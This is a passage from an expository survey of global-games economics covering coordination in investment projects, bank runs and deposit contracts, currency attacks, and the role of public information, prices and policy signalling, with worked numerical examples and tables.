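A large investor could also do harm by taking up room, since a plant with a limited supply of water might give each farmer less when more of them join. Bunsupha and Ahuja (2018), in *Competing to Coordinate*, study this problem for speculators, who earn less from a falling currency if many have to buy it back at once. But they find that a large seller who is certain to attack always makes success more likely, however strong the crowding. Limiting the number of attackers can also help an attack. Suppose a successful plant produced benefits of 42 to be shared equally, and joining cost each farmer 5. Seven farmers would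 get 6 each, but ten would get only 4.2. With a limit of eight places, each would get 5.25, and the plant would be worth joining.

### When the alternative is another project

The farmers may have a choice between two water plants, each of which needs seven of them. They cannot both succeed, so there are three equilibria: everyone joins the first plant, everyone joins the second, or nobody invests. Suppose a farmer is sure that all nine others want to invest but thinks that each will choose a plant by tossing a coin. The chance that at least six choose the first plant is 25 percent, far below the 62.5 percent that makes investing worthwhile. The farmer stays out, although with a single plant the farmer would have been certain of success.

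The outside option is no longer fixed in this game, because a farmer who doesn't join the first plant can join the second, which is worth 3 if enough others join it and −5 if they don't. The payoff a farmer gives up by joining the first plant therefore depends on how many others join the second.

Rival stock exchanges are an example, because traders want to be where the other traders are. Sákovics and Steiner describe a contest between a London exchange and Deutsche Terminbörse over trade in an important German bond future. The two exchanges offered special terms to different groups of traders. Sákovics and Steiner advise courting traders who add a lot to the market but do not care much how busy it is.

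Suppose that everyone trades in London, that each exchange pays a trader 10 times the share of traders who use it, and that London charges a fee of 2 and its German rival a fee of 1. A trader in London gets 8. Under the uniform belief, the German exchange pays 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 on average, so if the 8 were a fixed outside option, moving would be worse by 4. But London pays 8 only while everyone stays. Under the same belief, half of the traders leave on average, so London pays 3 on average and moving is better by 1. Treating the payoff of staying as fixed therefore gives the wrong prediction. In practice, traders can see where others traded yesterday, which favours the established exchange and makes the uniform belief less plausible.

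*Multidimensional global games and some applications* (Vonnák, 2018) studies people who choose between two risky options and a safe one with a fixed payoff. Each risky option pays more if its own conditions are good and more people choose it, and people get a private signal about both. The cutoff for choosing one risky option depends on the signal about the other, because good news about one draws people away from the other. Adding a second risky option therefore weakens coordination on the first, and merging the two restores it.

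One of Vonnák's applications is the currency used in the world oil trade. In some cases, a trader would give up the dollar if there were one new currency, but would keep it if there were two. Fujimoto's earlier model (2014) has the same structure but is closer to a regime change game, because each target either falls or holds.

Unlike most results on private information, the proof that there is only one equilibrium needs large errors in people's signals. If the errors in the two signals are equally large and unrelated, their standard deviation must be above about 0.85, in a model where an option improves by only 1 when everyone joins it. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the result is still unproved for people with accurate information, the case that most work on single projects relies on.

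Merging targets can also help speculators. Vonnák applies the model to a common European bond, which would replace the separate bonds of several countries. Its usual advantage is averaging out the countries' individual risks. But speculators who had to choose between several countries could then all attack the same bond, which can leave the participating countries more vulnerable.

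## Bank runs, where the payoff of withdrawing is not fixed

Bank depositors also take part in a joint project, because their bank can keep its long-term investments only if enough of them leave their money in. Their outside option is to withdraw, which is not completely safe because it pays less once so many people withdraw that the bank runs out of money.

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, added private signals to Diamond and Dybvig's bank model, in which a run and no run are both equilibria. With these signals, the state of the economy determines whether a run happens, so Goldstein and Pauzner could calculate how likely a run is and how that depends on what the bank promises.

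### The deposit contract

The bank offers Diamond and Dybvig's contract. Everyone deposits 1, and the bank promises r, a little more than 1, to anyone who withdraws after one period. A share e of depositors turn out to need their money then. The others, called late consumers here, can wait another period and share whatever is left.

Unlike in Diamond and Dybvig's model, the long-term investment can fail. Each unit invested still returns 1 if the bank ends the investment early, but after two periods it returns R with probability p(θ) and nothing otherwise. Here θ is the state of the economy, not a share of people as in the attack game, and a higher θ makes success more likely.

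Suppose 100 people each deposit 1 in a bank that promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws early, and 20 of them need their money early. If only those 20 withdraw, the bank pays out 25 and keeps 75 invested for the other 80, the late consumers. If 80 people withdraw, the bank has to end all its investments to pay them, and those who stayed get nothing. The bank therefore fails if at least 60 of the 80 late consumers, or three quarters, join the 20 who withdraw in any case.

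When exactly 80 people withdraw, each gets 1.25. When all 100 do, the last 20 in the queue get nothing, so the average payout falls to 1.00. Someone who doesn't know their place in the queue can therefore expect between 1.00 and 1.25 from a failing bank, depending on how many others run.

Morris and Shin change the model so that the remaining cash is divided equally instead of paid out first come, first served. The average payoff is the same, but a risk-averse person prefers a certain 1.00 to an 80 percent chance of 1.25, so equal division makes running more attractive.

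### The incentive to run peaks when the bank just fails

Suppose the long-term investment returns 2 on average, for example because it has an 80 percent chance of returning 2.5. The table gives a late consumer's average payoffs.

| Late consumers who withdraw | Withdrawing pays | Staying pays | Gain from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.88 | −0.63 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.67 | −0.42 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
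| 62.5% | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 87.5% | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Down to the 75 percent row, each extra withdrawal makes withdrawing more attractive. After that, the bank has already failed and staying pays zero however many others withdraw. More people then compete for a fixed amount of cash, so the gain from withdrawing shrinks. Goldstein and Pauzner call this one-sided strategic complementarity. More withdrawals always make staying less attractive as long as it is the better choice, but the relation can reverse once it no longer is.

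The usual proof of a single threshold assumes that a depositor has the strongest incentive to run when she expects everyone else to run. In this bank, her incentive is strongest when she expects exactly 75 percent of the late consumers to run.

Goldstein and Pauzner expect the same pattern of incentives in other markets. A young company may need a certain number of investors to be viable, but investors beyond that number push up the share price and make buying less profitable. In a falling market, traders rush to sell before the price collapses, but once enough have sold, the low price is a reason to hold.

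### Why there is still one threshold

Each depositor sees a signal of θ with a uniformly distributed error of at most ε. The model also needs extreme cases at both ends of the range of θ. At very low θ, late consumers withdraw even if all the others stay. At very high θ, Goldstein and Pauzner assume that even ending the investment early returns R, so the bank can pay everyone.

They also suggest another reason why depositors might not run on a very strong bank, which is that a rich outsider would buy any bank that is certain to do well. They find this plausible for a single bank but less so if the bank represents the whole world economy, since nobody would be left to buy it. If no bank is strong enough to make waiting the best choice whatever other depositors do, there are several equilibria, including one in which people run whatever they see. The equilibrium with the same threshold is still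 the natural one to select, for example if depositors never run on a bank they know to be in excellent condition.

The proof begins with equilibria in which all late consumers use the same cutoff signal. As the cutoff rises, a late consumer whose signal is exactly at the cutoff has the same beliefs about how many others will run, but better news about the investment. Staying therefore becomes steadily more attractive to that consumer, so only one cutoff makes them indifferent between staying and running.

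The next step is to check that people with lower signals want to run. Someone who sees a slightly lower signal considers a slightly lower range of states possible. This range loses states at the top, where few people run and staying is better, and gains states at the bottom, where every late consumer runs and withdrawing is better. Both changes favour withdrawing. The gain from withdrawing is past its peak in the added states, but it is still positive.

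The harder part is to rule out equilibria without a single threshold, such as one in which depositors stay at some low signals, run at middling ones and stay again at high ones. Depositors at both edges of the middle band would have to be indifferent between running and staying. At the upper edge, everyone just below runs and everyone above stays, so as θ rises, the number of withdrawals falls as fast as the errors in the signals allow. At the lower edge, the investment is worse, at least as many people run in the matching states, and their number changes no faster. Staying is therefore less attractive to a depositor there than to one at the upper edge, so they can't both be indifferent. This step uses one-sided complementarity in full, whereas the earlier steps needed only that the gain from withdrawing changes sign once.

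Uniform errors make these comparisons possible because they give equal weight to every state within a depositor's margin of error and put a fixed limit on how quickly the number of withdrawals can change with θ. For normal and exponential errors, among others, Morris and Shin's weaker result still gives exactly one cutoff equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out equilibria without a cutoff.

### How good the news must be

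With very accurate signals, the marginal depositor knows θ almost exactly and considers every number of withdrawals by late consumers equally likely. If n is the share of all depositors who withdraw, the marginal depositor thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between e and 1. Let u(x) be the value to a depositor of consuming x, with u(0) = 0. The threshold θ* then solves

u(r) × (1 − er + ln r) / r = p(θ*) × ∫ u(R(1 − nr)/(1 − n)) dn

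where the integral runs from n = e to n = 1/r, the share at which the bank fails. The left side adds up what withdrawing is worth. The part 1 − er comes from the cases in which the bank survives, and ln r from the cases in which it fails and only some people in the queue get their money. The right side covers staying, which is worth something only if the bank survives.

In the example, withdrawing pays 1.22 on average under the uniform belief, and staying pays 0.50 times the expected long-term return. Depositors who care only about the average amount of money they get are therefore indifferent when that return is about 2.41. If it is 2, everybody runs and gets 1.00 on average, although late consumers would have averaged 1.88 if they had all stayed.

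When the expected return is below 1.33, late consumers would run even if they were sure that nobody else would. Between 1.33 and 2.41, they run only because they expect others to, which Goldstein and Pauzner call a panic-based run. In this model, news about the economy determines what depositors fear others will do, so bad news and fear of other depositors jointly explain bank runs, though they are often presented as rival explanations.

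If withdrawing paid a fixed 1.25 even from a failed bank, the threshold would be 2.48 instead of 2.41. The queue therefore makes runs slightly rarer, and treating the outside option as fixed overstates the threshold only a little. The same assumption causes a much larger error in calculating what a run costs, because it implies that people leave with 1.25 each when the bank has only 1.00 per person.

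### What a higher promise costs

Goldstein and Pauzner prove that a higher promised payment makes runs more likely. It raises the reward for withdrawing and leaves less for those who stay. Late consumers also know that the others are more tempted to withdraw, which makes staying even riskier. A higher promise also discourages runs, because fewer people in the queue get any money after a failure, but this effect is weaker than the others as long as the signals are accurate enough. The next table uses the same depositors as before.

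| Promise r | Late consumers run even if all others stay, when the expected return is below | A run happens when the expected return is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.56 |
| 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.41 |

If the bank promises exactly 1 to each person who withdraws, it can pay everybody, and each person who stays keeps a whole unit invested however many others leave. There is then no coordination problem, and people run only when ending the investments is the better use of the money. If the bank promises 1.05, panics occur under a wide range of conditions.

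A bank promises more than 1 to insure people who need their money early, and Goldstein and Pauzner assume enough risk aversion to make this worthwhile. They find that the bank should do so even though it causes some panics, provided that the states in which it is best to end the investments early are not too likely. The first small increase above 1 brings a real gain from insurance, and the additional runs it causes do almost no harm because they happen in states where ending the investment and keeping it are worth nearly the same. In states where runs would happen anyway, however, a promise above 1 leaves some people with nothing, and this loss is small only if such states are rare.

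The condition that bad news be "not too likely" can be strict. Suppose that consuming x is worth 2x/(1 + 2x) to a depositor, that R is 4, and that one fifth of depositors need money early. A late consumer would then prefer a certain 1 to the investment if its chance of success was below 75 percent. Promising slightly more than 1 makes depositors better off only if the probability of such bad news is below about 5 or 6 percent.

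Goldstein and Pauzner show that the best promise is lower than the one a planner would choose if runs could be ignored, so a bank gives up some useful insurance to have fewer runs. In the example, that planner would promise about 1.5 if the investment succeeded 97 percent of the time on average. A bank that promised more than about 1.16 would face a run in all but the very best states. Even a promise of 1.05 raises the chance of success needed to prevent a run from 75 to 83 percent.

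#### Other contracts

The analysis above takes the form of the contract as given, but Elamin (2013), in *On the Non-Optimality of a Diamond-Dybvig Contract in the Goldstein-Pauzner Environment*, argues that this form is often not the best one. The long-term investment can fail, so late consumers risk ending up with nothing, and cautious people would want to keep some cash in reserve. In the example, someone investing alone would put everything into the long-term investment only if its average chance of success was at least 96 percent.

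Elamin shows that Goldstein and Pauzner's contract is the best available if an extra bit of consumption is not worth too much to a person who has nothing. Otherwise, the best contract sets money aside for late consumers and might not promise early consumers more than 1, in which case there is no reason to run. Elamin's example of such a contract uses preferences under which having nothing is infinitely bad, which Goldstein and Pauzner rule out. This is a small flaw, since the same contract would be best if having nothing were very bad but not infinitely so.

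Other economists have studied whether a bank could eliminate runs by making each payment depend on how many people have already withdrawn. Goldstein and Pauzner note that banks don't offer such contracts, perhaps because a bank could lie about the number of withdrawals and pay its customers less. They also point to a drawback of deposit insurance that the simplest version of Diamond and Dybvig's model leaves out. An insured bank doesn't bear the full cost of a run, so it promises depositors too much, and runs happen more often than they should.

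### Fund managers and a fixed outside option

*Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort* (Rochet and Vives, 2004) is about a different kind of run, in which fund managers acting for large investors refuse to renew short-term loans to a bank. A manager gets a benefit B for recovering the money. Withdrawing earns B even if the bank fails, but it lowers the manager's payoff by C, for example through lost reputation, because it amounts to admitting a bad investment.

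If B is 10 and C is 2, withdrawing pays the manager 8 whatever happens, while staying pays 10 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. The outside option is fixed again, and the relative cost c is 0.8. More withdrawals never make withdrawing less attractive, so the standard proof works without assuming uniform errors. Goldstein and Pauzner remark that this avoids the technical problem by assumption. Rochet and Vives reply that fund managers do make these decisions in the market for loans between banks, and that modelling the investors directly would complicate the analysis without helping answer their question. However, the payoff is fixed only for the manager, and the investors may still lose some of their money.

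Rochet and Vives asked whether a solvent bank can fail for lack of cash. Suppose a bank has deposits of 100, cash of 10, and loans that will eventually bring in V. It is solvent if V is at least 90. If withdrawals exceed its cash, it has to sell loans for only 80 percent of their value.

The marginal manager considers every share of withdrawals equally likely and tolerates a 20 percent risk of failure. The bank therefore fails if it could not survive losing 80 percent of its deposits. To pay out 80, it would use its cash of 10 and sell loans worth 87.5 to raise the other 70. It would need another 20 for the remaining depositors, so V must be at least 107.5. A bank with V between 90 and 107.5 is solvent but still fails.

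Above 112.5, the bank could survive the withdrawal of every deposit, so this model has an upper extreme without special assumptions about technology or rich outsiders.

More cash would help, but the bank would need 80 in cash against deposits of 100 to rule out such failures completely. Rochet and Vives consider that kind of remedy too expensive, because the cash would earn nothing. They turn to Walter Bagehot's 1873 advice that a central bank should lend to banks that are solvent but short of cash. If the bank in the example could borrow the missing 70 at 2 percent, it would owe 71.4 to the central bank and 20 to its depositors, and it would survive whenever V was at least 91.4. This works only if the central bank can tell which banks are solvent. Rochet and Vives assume it can, perhaps because it supervises them.

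### Regulating a bank that can have a run

Kashyap, Tsomocos and Vardoulakis (2024) argue in *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk* that a fixed payoff for fund managers leaves out the direct effect of deposit rates on the decision to run. Regulation changes those rates, which also affect depositors' welfare. They return to a model in which depositors decide for themselves whether to withdraw, and add a banker with money at stake and businesses that borrow.

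Depositors receive signals about the price the bank would get for its loans if it had to call them in. This makes the outside option depend on the state of the bank as well as on what other depositors do.

| Model | Withdrawing from a bank that survives | Withdrawing from a bank that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Pauzner | The promise r | r or nothing, with worse odds the more people withdraw |
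| Rochet and Vives, for the manager | B − C | B − C |
| Kashyap and colleagues | The promised amount | The promised amount or nothing, with better odds the more the loans fetch |

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has 10 in cash and 90 in loans. If everybody withdraws and the loans sell at 60 percent of their value, depositors get 64 on average. At 80 percent they get 82. Those who stay get nothing in either case, so once a full run is certain, depositors gain more by joining it at the stronger bank. Better news therefore does not always discourage running. Kashyap and colleagues prove that there is still only one threshold, at least among equilibria with a common cutoff, when signals are very accurate and their errors are uniform. They show that better news must favour staying wherever the marginal depositor is indifferent, which is enough because a gain from staying that rises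 wherever it equals zero can equal zero only once.

A bank in this model can suffer a run even if it has enough cash for everyone. The banker has to monitor borrowers, who would otherwise claim that their projects had failed and repay nothing. Monitoring costs the same however few loans are left. If withdrawals force the bank to call in many of its loans, the profit on the rest may no longer cover that cost. The banker then stops monitoring, and the depositors who did not withdraw lose their money. A rule that sharply reduces bank profits can therefore cause the runs it is supposed to prevent.

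Compared with what a planner would choose, the banker funds too much of the bank with deposits, and may also choose the wrong mix of loans and cash and the wrong amount of lending. Correcting all three takes three rules. Minimum levels of capital and liquid assets reduce the risk of a run but also restrict lending, so the third rule has to target the amount of lending directly, for example through a subsidy or a tax. A planner who favours savers over borrowers wants less lending and more cash, while one who favours borrowers wants more lending. Both want the banker to put in more equity.

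Kashyap and colleagues leave out deposit insurance and the rules for closing failing banks, which others have studied with similar methods. They cite Schilling (2022), who found that intervening aggressively in a failing bank can be counterproductive.

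## Public information, market prices and policy signals

The threshold of 1 − c comes from a game in which people know only their private estimates of θ. Real speculators and depositors also see the same news, prices and announcements. From these, each person learns about the regime and about what everyone else has learned. If the public information is accurate enough, it restores the multiple equilibria that private information removed.

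An event can affect an attack by changing c, the chance of success that a person needs before acting, or by changing the chance of success that the person expects. For example, a fee on currency trades changes c, and a newspaper report changes the expected chance. A change in interest rates can do both, so its effect is harder to predict.

### Adding one public signal

Suppose everyone sees a public signal y, which equals θ plus a normally distributed error with precision α. Each person also sees a private signal x with precision β. Precision is one divided by the variance, so an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a precision of 25. The mathematics is the same if the public signal is replaced by a shared starting belief about θ, centred on y with precision α.

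A person who combines the two signals expects θ to be (αy + βx)/(α + β), and this estimate has precision α + β. If people act on private signals below x*, and the status quo falls at strengths up to θ*, the two equilibrium conditions are

Φ(√β (x* − θ*)) = θ* (the critical-mass condition)

Φ(√(α + β) (θ* − (αy + βx*)/(α + β))) = c (the indifference condition)

Only the second has changed. Solving the first for x* and substituting the result into the second gives

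α(θ* − y) − √β Φ⁻¹(θ*) = √(α + β) Φ⁻¹(c)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. Without public information, α is 0 and the equation reduces to θ* = 1 − c.

As θ* goes up, the first term on the left rises at the rate α. The second term pulls the left side down at a rate of at least √(2πβ), because the slope of Φ⁻¹ is never less than √(2π), or about 2.5. If α is no larger than √(2πβ), the left side never rises and equals the right side only once. There is therefore one equilibrium for every possible y if and only if

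β ≥ α²/(2π)

Morris and Shin derived this test, and *Private and Public Information in Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises* (Metz, 2003) sets it out step by step. In terms of standard deviations, the private signals' standard deviation must be no more than about 2.5 times the square of the public signal's. If the public signal has a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit for the private signals is about 0.1. If the public signal's standard deviation is 0.1, the limit falls to about 0.025.

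The next table gives the attack threshold for the running example, with c = 0.4, when the public signal has a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Standard deviation of private signals | Public signal 0.5 | Public signal 0.6 | Public signal 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.02, 0.35 or 1.00 | 0.00, 0.56 or 0.99 | 0.00, 0.79 or 0.94 |

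When private signals are very accurate, people nearly ignore the public signal and the threshold stays close to 0.6. With private errors of 0.1, just inside the limit, raising the public signal from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 0.72 to 0.12. With private errors of 0.2 the test fails, and three thresholds are possible if the public signal is between about 0.43 and 0.72. Outside that range, the public signal is clear enough to leave a single threshold.

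Whether several equilibria survive when everyone is very well informed therefore depends on how fast public information improves relative to private information. Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, showed that the equilibria approach those of the common-knowledge game if the variance of the public signal shrinks at more than half the rate of the private signal's variance.

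### Why public news moves people so much

The uniform belief no longer holds when there is public news. If private errors are 0.05 and the public signal is 0.7, the marginal agent has a private signal of 0.51. Because the public signal is higher, this agent suspects that their own signal is too low and that most others have seen higher ones. Their chance of success is 40 percent, compared with 49 percent under a uniform belief. People with signals just below 0.51 can work this out, so the high public signal also makes them expect fewer people to act.

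Public news can have a large effect even if it hardly changes anyone's estimate of θ. Suppose the private errors are 0.01 and the public error is 0.07, which meets the test for a single equilibrium. People then give the public signal only 2 percent of the weight in their estimates. If θ is 0.6 and the public signal is 0.55, the threshold is 0.74, so practically everyone attacks and the status quo falls. If the public signal is 0.65 instead, the threshold is 0.40 and practically nobody attacks. Each person's estimate of θ differs by only 0.002 between the two cases.

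Morris and Shin measure this with a publicity multiplier. They calculate how much a person's private signal must change to offset a change in the public signal, first to keep the person's estimate of θ the same and then to keep the person indifferent between acting and not acting. The multiplier is the second amount divided by the first. The running example has private errors of 0.05, public errors of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6. If the public signal falls by 0.01, the private signal must rise by 0.0006 to keep the estimate the same and by 0.0105 to keep the person indifferent, so the multiplier is about 17.

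Morris and Shin write that the multiplier is very small when private information is very accurate, but their formula gives the opposite. With private errors of 0.01, the multiplier in the example rises to about 44, because the weight people give the public signal in their estimates falls faster than its influence on what they do. The total influence of public news does become small: the cutoff signal moves by 0.11 for each unit of public news, compared with 1.05 before.

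Their evidence is mostly anecdotal. Financial markets often react strongly to central bank statements that tell traders nothing new, and a conference call with hundreds of participants moves a market more than private briefings with the same content. Chwe (1998) tested the idea more systematically using the price of television advertising during the Super Bowl, which costs more per viewer than other advertising. Chwe found that advertisers who pay this premium sell goods that people prefer to buy if others do, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer, and not goods like batteries. This fits the theory, although Chwe had to judge in advance which goods belonged in which group.

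Heinemann and Illing studied private information alone and found that greater precision always reduces the danger of a crisis. Metz shows that with both public and private information, more precise public information makes a crisis less likely when economic conditions are good and more likely when they are bad. More precise private information has the opposite effect in each case. In the running example with private errors of 0.05, reducing the public error from 0.2 to 0.15 lowers the threshold from 0.51 to 0.20 if the public signal is 0.7, but raises it from 0.69 to 0.85 if the signal is 0.5.

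Metz assumes that a central bank chooses the precision of its statistics before it knows the state of the economy, for example by deciding whether to publish preliminary figures. A bank that chose afterwards would want to publish only good news, so its silence would also be informative.

The outside option also matters more when people have public information. In the running example, raising it from 6 to 7 raises c from 0.4 to 0.5, which lowers the threshold by 0.1 if people have only private signals. With private errors of 0.05, public errors of 0.2 and a public signal of 0.6, the threshold falls from 0.61 to 0.40, about twice as much. In both cases, the higher outside option makes the marginal agent less willing to act. With a public signal, people must also allow for the effect of the higher outside option on others who saw the same signal.

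### Prices that gather private information

So far the accuracy of the public signal has not depended on what people know privately. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, argue that this is unrealistic in a crisis, when people closely watch market prices that reflect what others know. They mention Argentina in 2001, where newspapers and investors followed the peso's worsening forward rate and the loss of bank deposits for months before the collapse.

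In Angeletos and Werning's model, people first trade an asset that pays θ, and then decide whether to attack. They buy if their private signal is above the price and sell if it is below. The price would reveal θ exactly, except that the asset's supply varies randomly and nobody observes it. Trading profits are separate from the payoffs of the attack, so c stays the same and the price changes only beliefs.

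When the typical error in private signals halves, people trade four times as much on any given gap between their signal and the price, because they face less risk. The same random variation in supply then moves the price only a quarter as much. The standard deviation of the error in the price is γσ_sσ_x², where γ is people's risk aversion and σ_s and σ_x are the standard deviations of supply and of the errors in private signals. The table below sets γσ_s to 20.

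| Private errors | Error in the price | Largest private error that allows one equilibrium | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.6 | One |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.1003 | One, barely |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.006 | Several |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | Several |

More accurate private information leads to several equilibria here, but to only one when the public signal has fixed accuracy. As the errors disappear, the status quo can fall or survive at any strength θ between 0 and 1, as it can when everyone knows θ.

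Better information can also make crises more random while there is still only one equilibrium. Changes in the asset's supply of one standard deviation either way move the threshold between 0.50 and 0.70 in the first row and between 0.41 and 0.78 in the second, so random variation in supply determines the outcome for more regimes.

Angeletos and Werning also let the asset's payout fall with the size of the attack, as a country's shares might in a crisis. A higher price then discourages attacks, which raises the payout and can make demand for the asset rise with its price. Demand can meet supply at three prices, a high one with a small attack, a low one with a large attack, and one in between. In this version, people know what to do once they see the price, but which price the market will reach is uncertain.

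The result also holds without a financial market. If a television programme broadcasts the private signal of one person chosen at random, the public signal is as accurate as each private one, as in the last row of the earlier table. There is then a single equilibrium only if the private errors are at least 0.4, which is very large because the outcome is in doubt only for strengths between 0 and 1. If the programme broadcasts ten people's signals, the errors must be at least 4. Angeletos and Werning get a similar result when everybody sees a noisy report of how many others are attacking, which is how news of a bank run spreads.

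Their conclusion depends on how well the price can reflect θ. If the asset's payout also contains a random part unrelated to θ, trading on private signals is always risky, however accurate the signals are. The error in the price then has a minimum size, and very accurate private signals again produce one equilibrium, though several remain possible at intermediate accuracy. If the payout depends on the attack, however, several equilibria persist even when private signals are almost exact.

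### Interest rates inform and cost money

A speculator who borrows a currency to sell it has to pay interest, so the interest rate, unlike the price in the last model, enters the payoff of attacking. A higher rate increases c, which alone would lower the threshold. But speculators may also read the higher rate as a sign that many others are already selling, which makes success look more likely and works against the first effect.

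Tsyvinski, Mukherji and Hellwig (2006), in *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, model a currency attack in which the market determines a rate of this kind. They find several equilibria except in special cases, and conclude that the uniqueness results do not apply to models in which currency crises happen through markets. According to Angeletos and Werning, much depends on whether a large loss of reserves or a high interest rate makes the central bank give up.

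Tarashev (2004) reaches nearly the opposite result with an interest rate that also plays both roles. Traders can know almost exactly how strong the economy is, and know that others know it, yet remain unsure how many will attack, because the rate changes how their decisions affect one another. There can then be a single equilibrium even if public information is too accurate to pass the usual test for one. The two results cannot both hold for every market, so the number of equilibria depends on how an attack moves the interest rate and how the rate affects the central bank. A model with a fixed outside option omits both effects.

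### Policy traps

A central bank can also deliberately raise the cost of an attack by increasing interest rates or taxing capital that leaves the country. Raising the cost c from 0.4 to 0.5 should lower the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, show that this calculation can be wrong because the bank knows more about its own strength than speculators do, and they will try to infer that strength from its decision to act.

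In their model, a policymaker first learns θ and chooses c. People then see c and their private signals and decide whether to attack. If the status quo survives, the policymaker gets θ minus the share of people who attacked. If it falls, the policymaker gets zero. Raising c above its lowest level reduces the policymaker's payoff in either case.

Suppose the lowest c is 0.4 and every increase of 0.1 lowers the policymaker's payoff by 0.2. There is always an equilibrium in which people ignore the policy and attack if their private signals are low. Raising c would then lower the policymaker's payoff without shrinking the attack, so the policymaker never does it, and regimes with strength up to 0.6 fall.

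In other equilibria, people stop attacking once c reaches a certain level, say 0.5. A policymaker with a strength below 0.2 would not accept a policy cost of 0.2 to save the regime, because the regime is worth less than that. A very strong policymaker would not accept it either, because it faces only a small attack. People who see c at 0.5 can therefore infer that the regime's strength is between these extremes. If each person expects the others to stay at home, staying at home is the best choice. The next table assumes private errors of 0.1.

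| Level of c that stops an attack | Regime falls if θ is below | Policymaker raises c if θ is between | Threshold if c were fixed at this level in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | Never | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.49 | 0.40 |

The last column shows only the effect of c on the attackers' payoffs, because people can learn nothing about θ from a policy fixed before the policymaker knows it. The second column also includes the effect of what people infer from the policy. Raising c from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the threshold by 0.1 through payoffs alone, but when people also draw inferences from the increase, the threshold can fall by 0.4 or not at all. The smallest signal saves the most regimes because even weak regimes can send it.

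Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap because the market's expectations determine whether a policy works, and therefore which policy is worth choosing. A regime with a strength of 0.3 would still fall if more than 30 percent attacked it after the increase in c, so only people's beliefs about what others will do protect it. A single large attacker would not have to guess what others will do, and would bring down any regime with a strength below 1.

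The result still holds when each person sees c with a small private error, even if the errors leave no one certain whether the policymaker did anything. A policymaker who visibly burned money could have the same effect, even though this would leave c and the outside option unchanged. This example separates the policy's effect on beliefs from its effect on payoffs more clearly than any interest rate could.

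### Predictions that hold in every equilibrium

A model with many equilibria can still rule out some outcomes. In the equilibria of the last table, regimes with a strength above 0.6 always survive, whereas with common knowledge of θ a regime can survive or fall at any strength up to 1. Angeletos and Pavan (2012) look for predictions that an outside observer can make without knowing which equilibrium people are in (*Selection-Free Predictions in Global Games with Endogenous Information and Multiple Equilibria*).

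They use a version of the round-by-round deletion from the game with private signals. Each round eliminates some attacking strategies and policies that could not be part of any equilibrium, which limits what people can infer from a policy. They then suppose that a random event the observer cannot see selects the equilibrium.

Stronger regimes are always less likely to fall. Policymakers intervene only when the regime is neither very weak nor very strong, and the probability of any intervention approaches zero as private signals improve. In the example, if private errors are 0.01 and people stop attacking at a c of 0.5, only regimes with strengths between 0.20 and 0.22 intervene. An economist studying such countries would hardly ever see an intervention, and could not tell from the lack of interventions whether the threshold was 0.2 or 0.6.

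Angeletos and Pavan also ask whether a policymaker should commit to a policy before learning θ, giving up the freedom to respond. Commitment would guarantee a single equilibrium, but a policymaker can prefer it only when it expects to be strong, since a weak one always does better with the option to intervene. These predictions concern probabilities, so a single crisis at a surprising time would not count against the theory. Testing them takes many comparable episodes and some measure of each regime's strength.

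### Who gains from a stronger signal

*The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) compares the policymaker's payoffs across equilibria in the same model, with private errors uniformly distributed between −σ and σ. If people require a stronger intervention before they stop attacking, the regimes that intervene incur higher intervention costs, and some weak regimes that could have saved themselves no longer can.

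A more expensive intervention may benefit regimes slightly too strong to need it. When a policymaker does nothing, people know that the regime is either weak or strong. Greater expense leads more weak regimes to do nothing, which encourages attacks. But it can also lower the strength at which regimes stop needing the intervention, so more fairly strong regimes do nothing too, which discourages attacks. Lukyanov proves that the second effect is larger if σ is above (1 − c)/(2c), where c is the intervention's lowest level, and that otherwise a stronger intervention hurts every policymaker it affects.

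When c is 0.4, σ must be above 0.75, so players would learn very little from private signals about which regimes between 0 and 1 are weak. When c is 0.9, any σ above about 0.06 is enough. The possible gain for strong regimes is therefore most plausible where the cost of attacking is high relative to the reward, as it is for protesters who risk prison.

Lukyanov also suggests that a heavy police presence can look like fear and provoke more people to attack. That may be true, but it does not happen in the equilibria the paper solves, where an intervention of the expected size stops the attack completely. The weak policymaker loses in those equilibria because of the cost of intervening.

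### Defenders whom nobody sees

The defender in all these models acts in public. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) studies a defender who acts in secret and at the same time as the attackers, for example a large investor who buys a currency while speculators sell it. The defender's purchases cancel part of the attack. The speculators' c is fixed, and they learn nothing from the defence because they cannot see it.

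The defender also has a private signal, and supports the currency only if the signal suggests that support would decide the outcome. A very weak currency would fall anyway, and a strong one doesn't need support. The speculators therefore expect resistance only at intermediate strengths. If they are cautious, attacks succeed only against weak currencies. In that range support often decides the outcome, so the defender is active, which justifies the speculators' caution. If they are bolder, the range in which support matters can shrink until the defence is no longer worth its cost. Both patterns can be equilibria.

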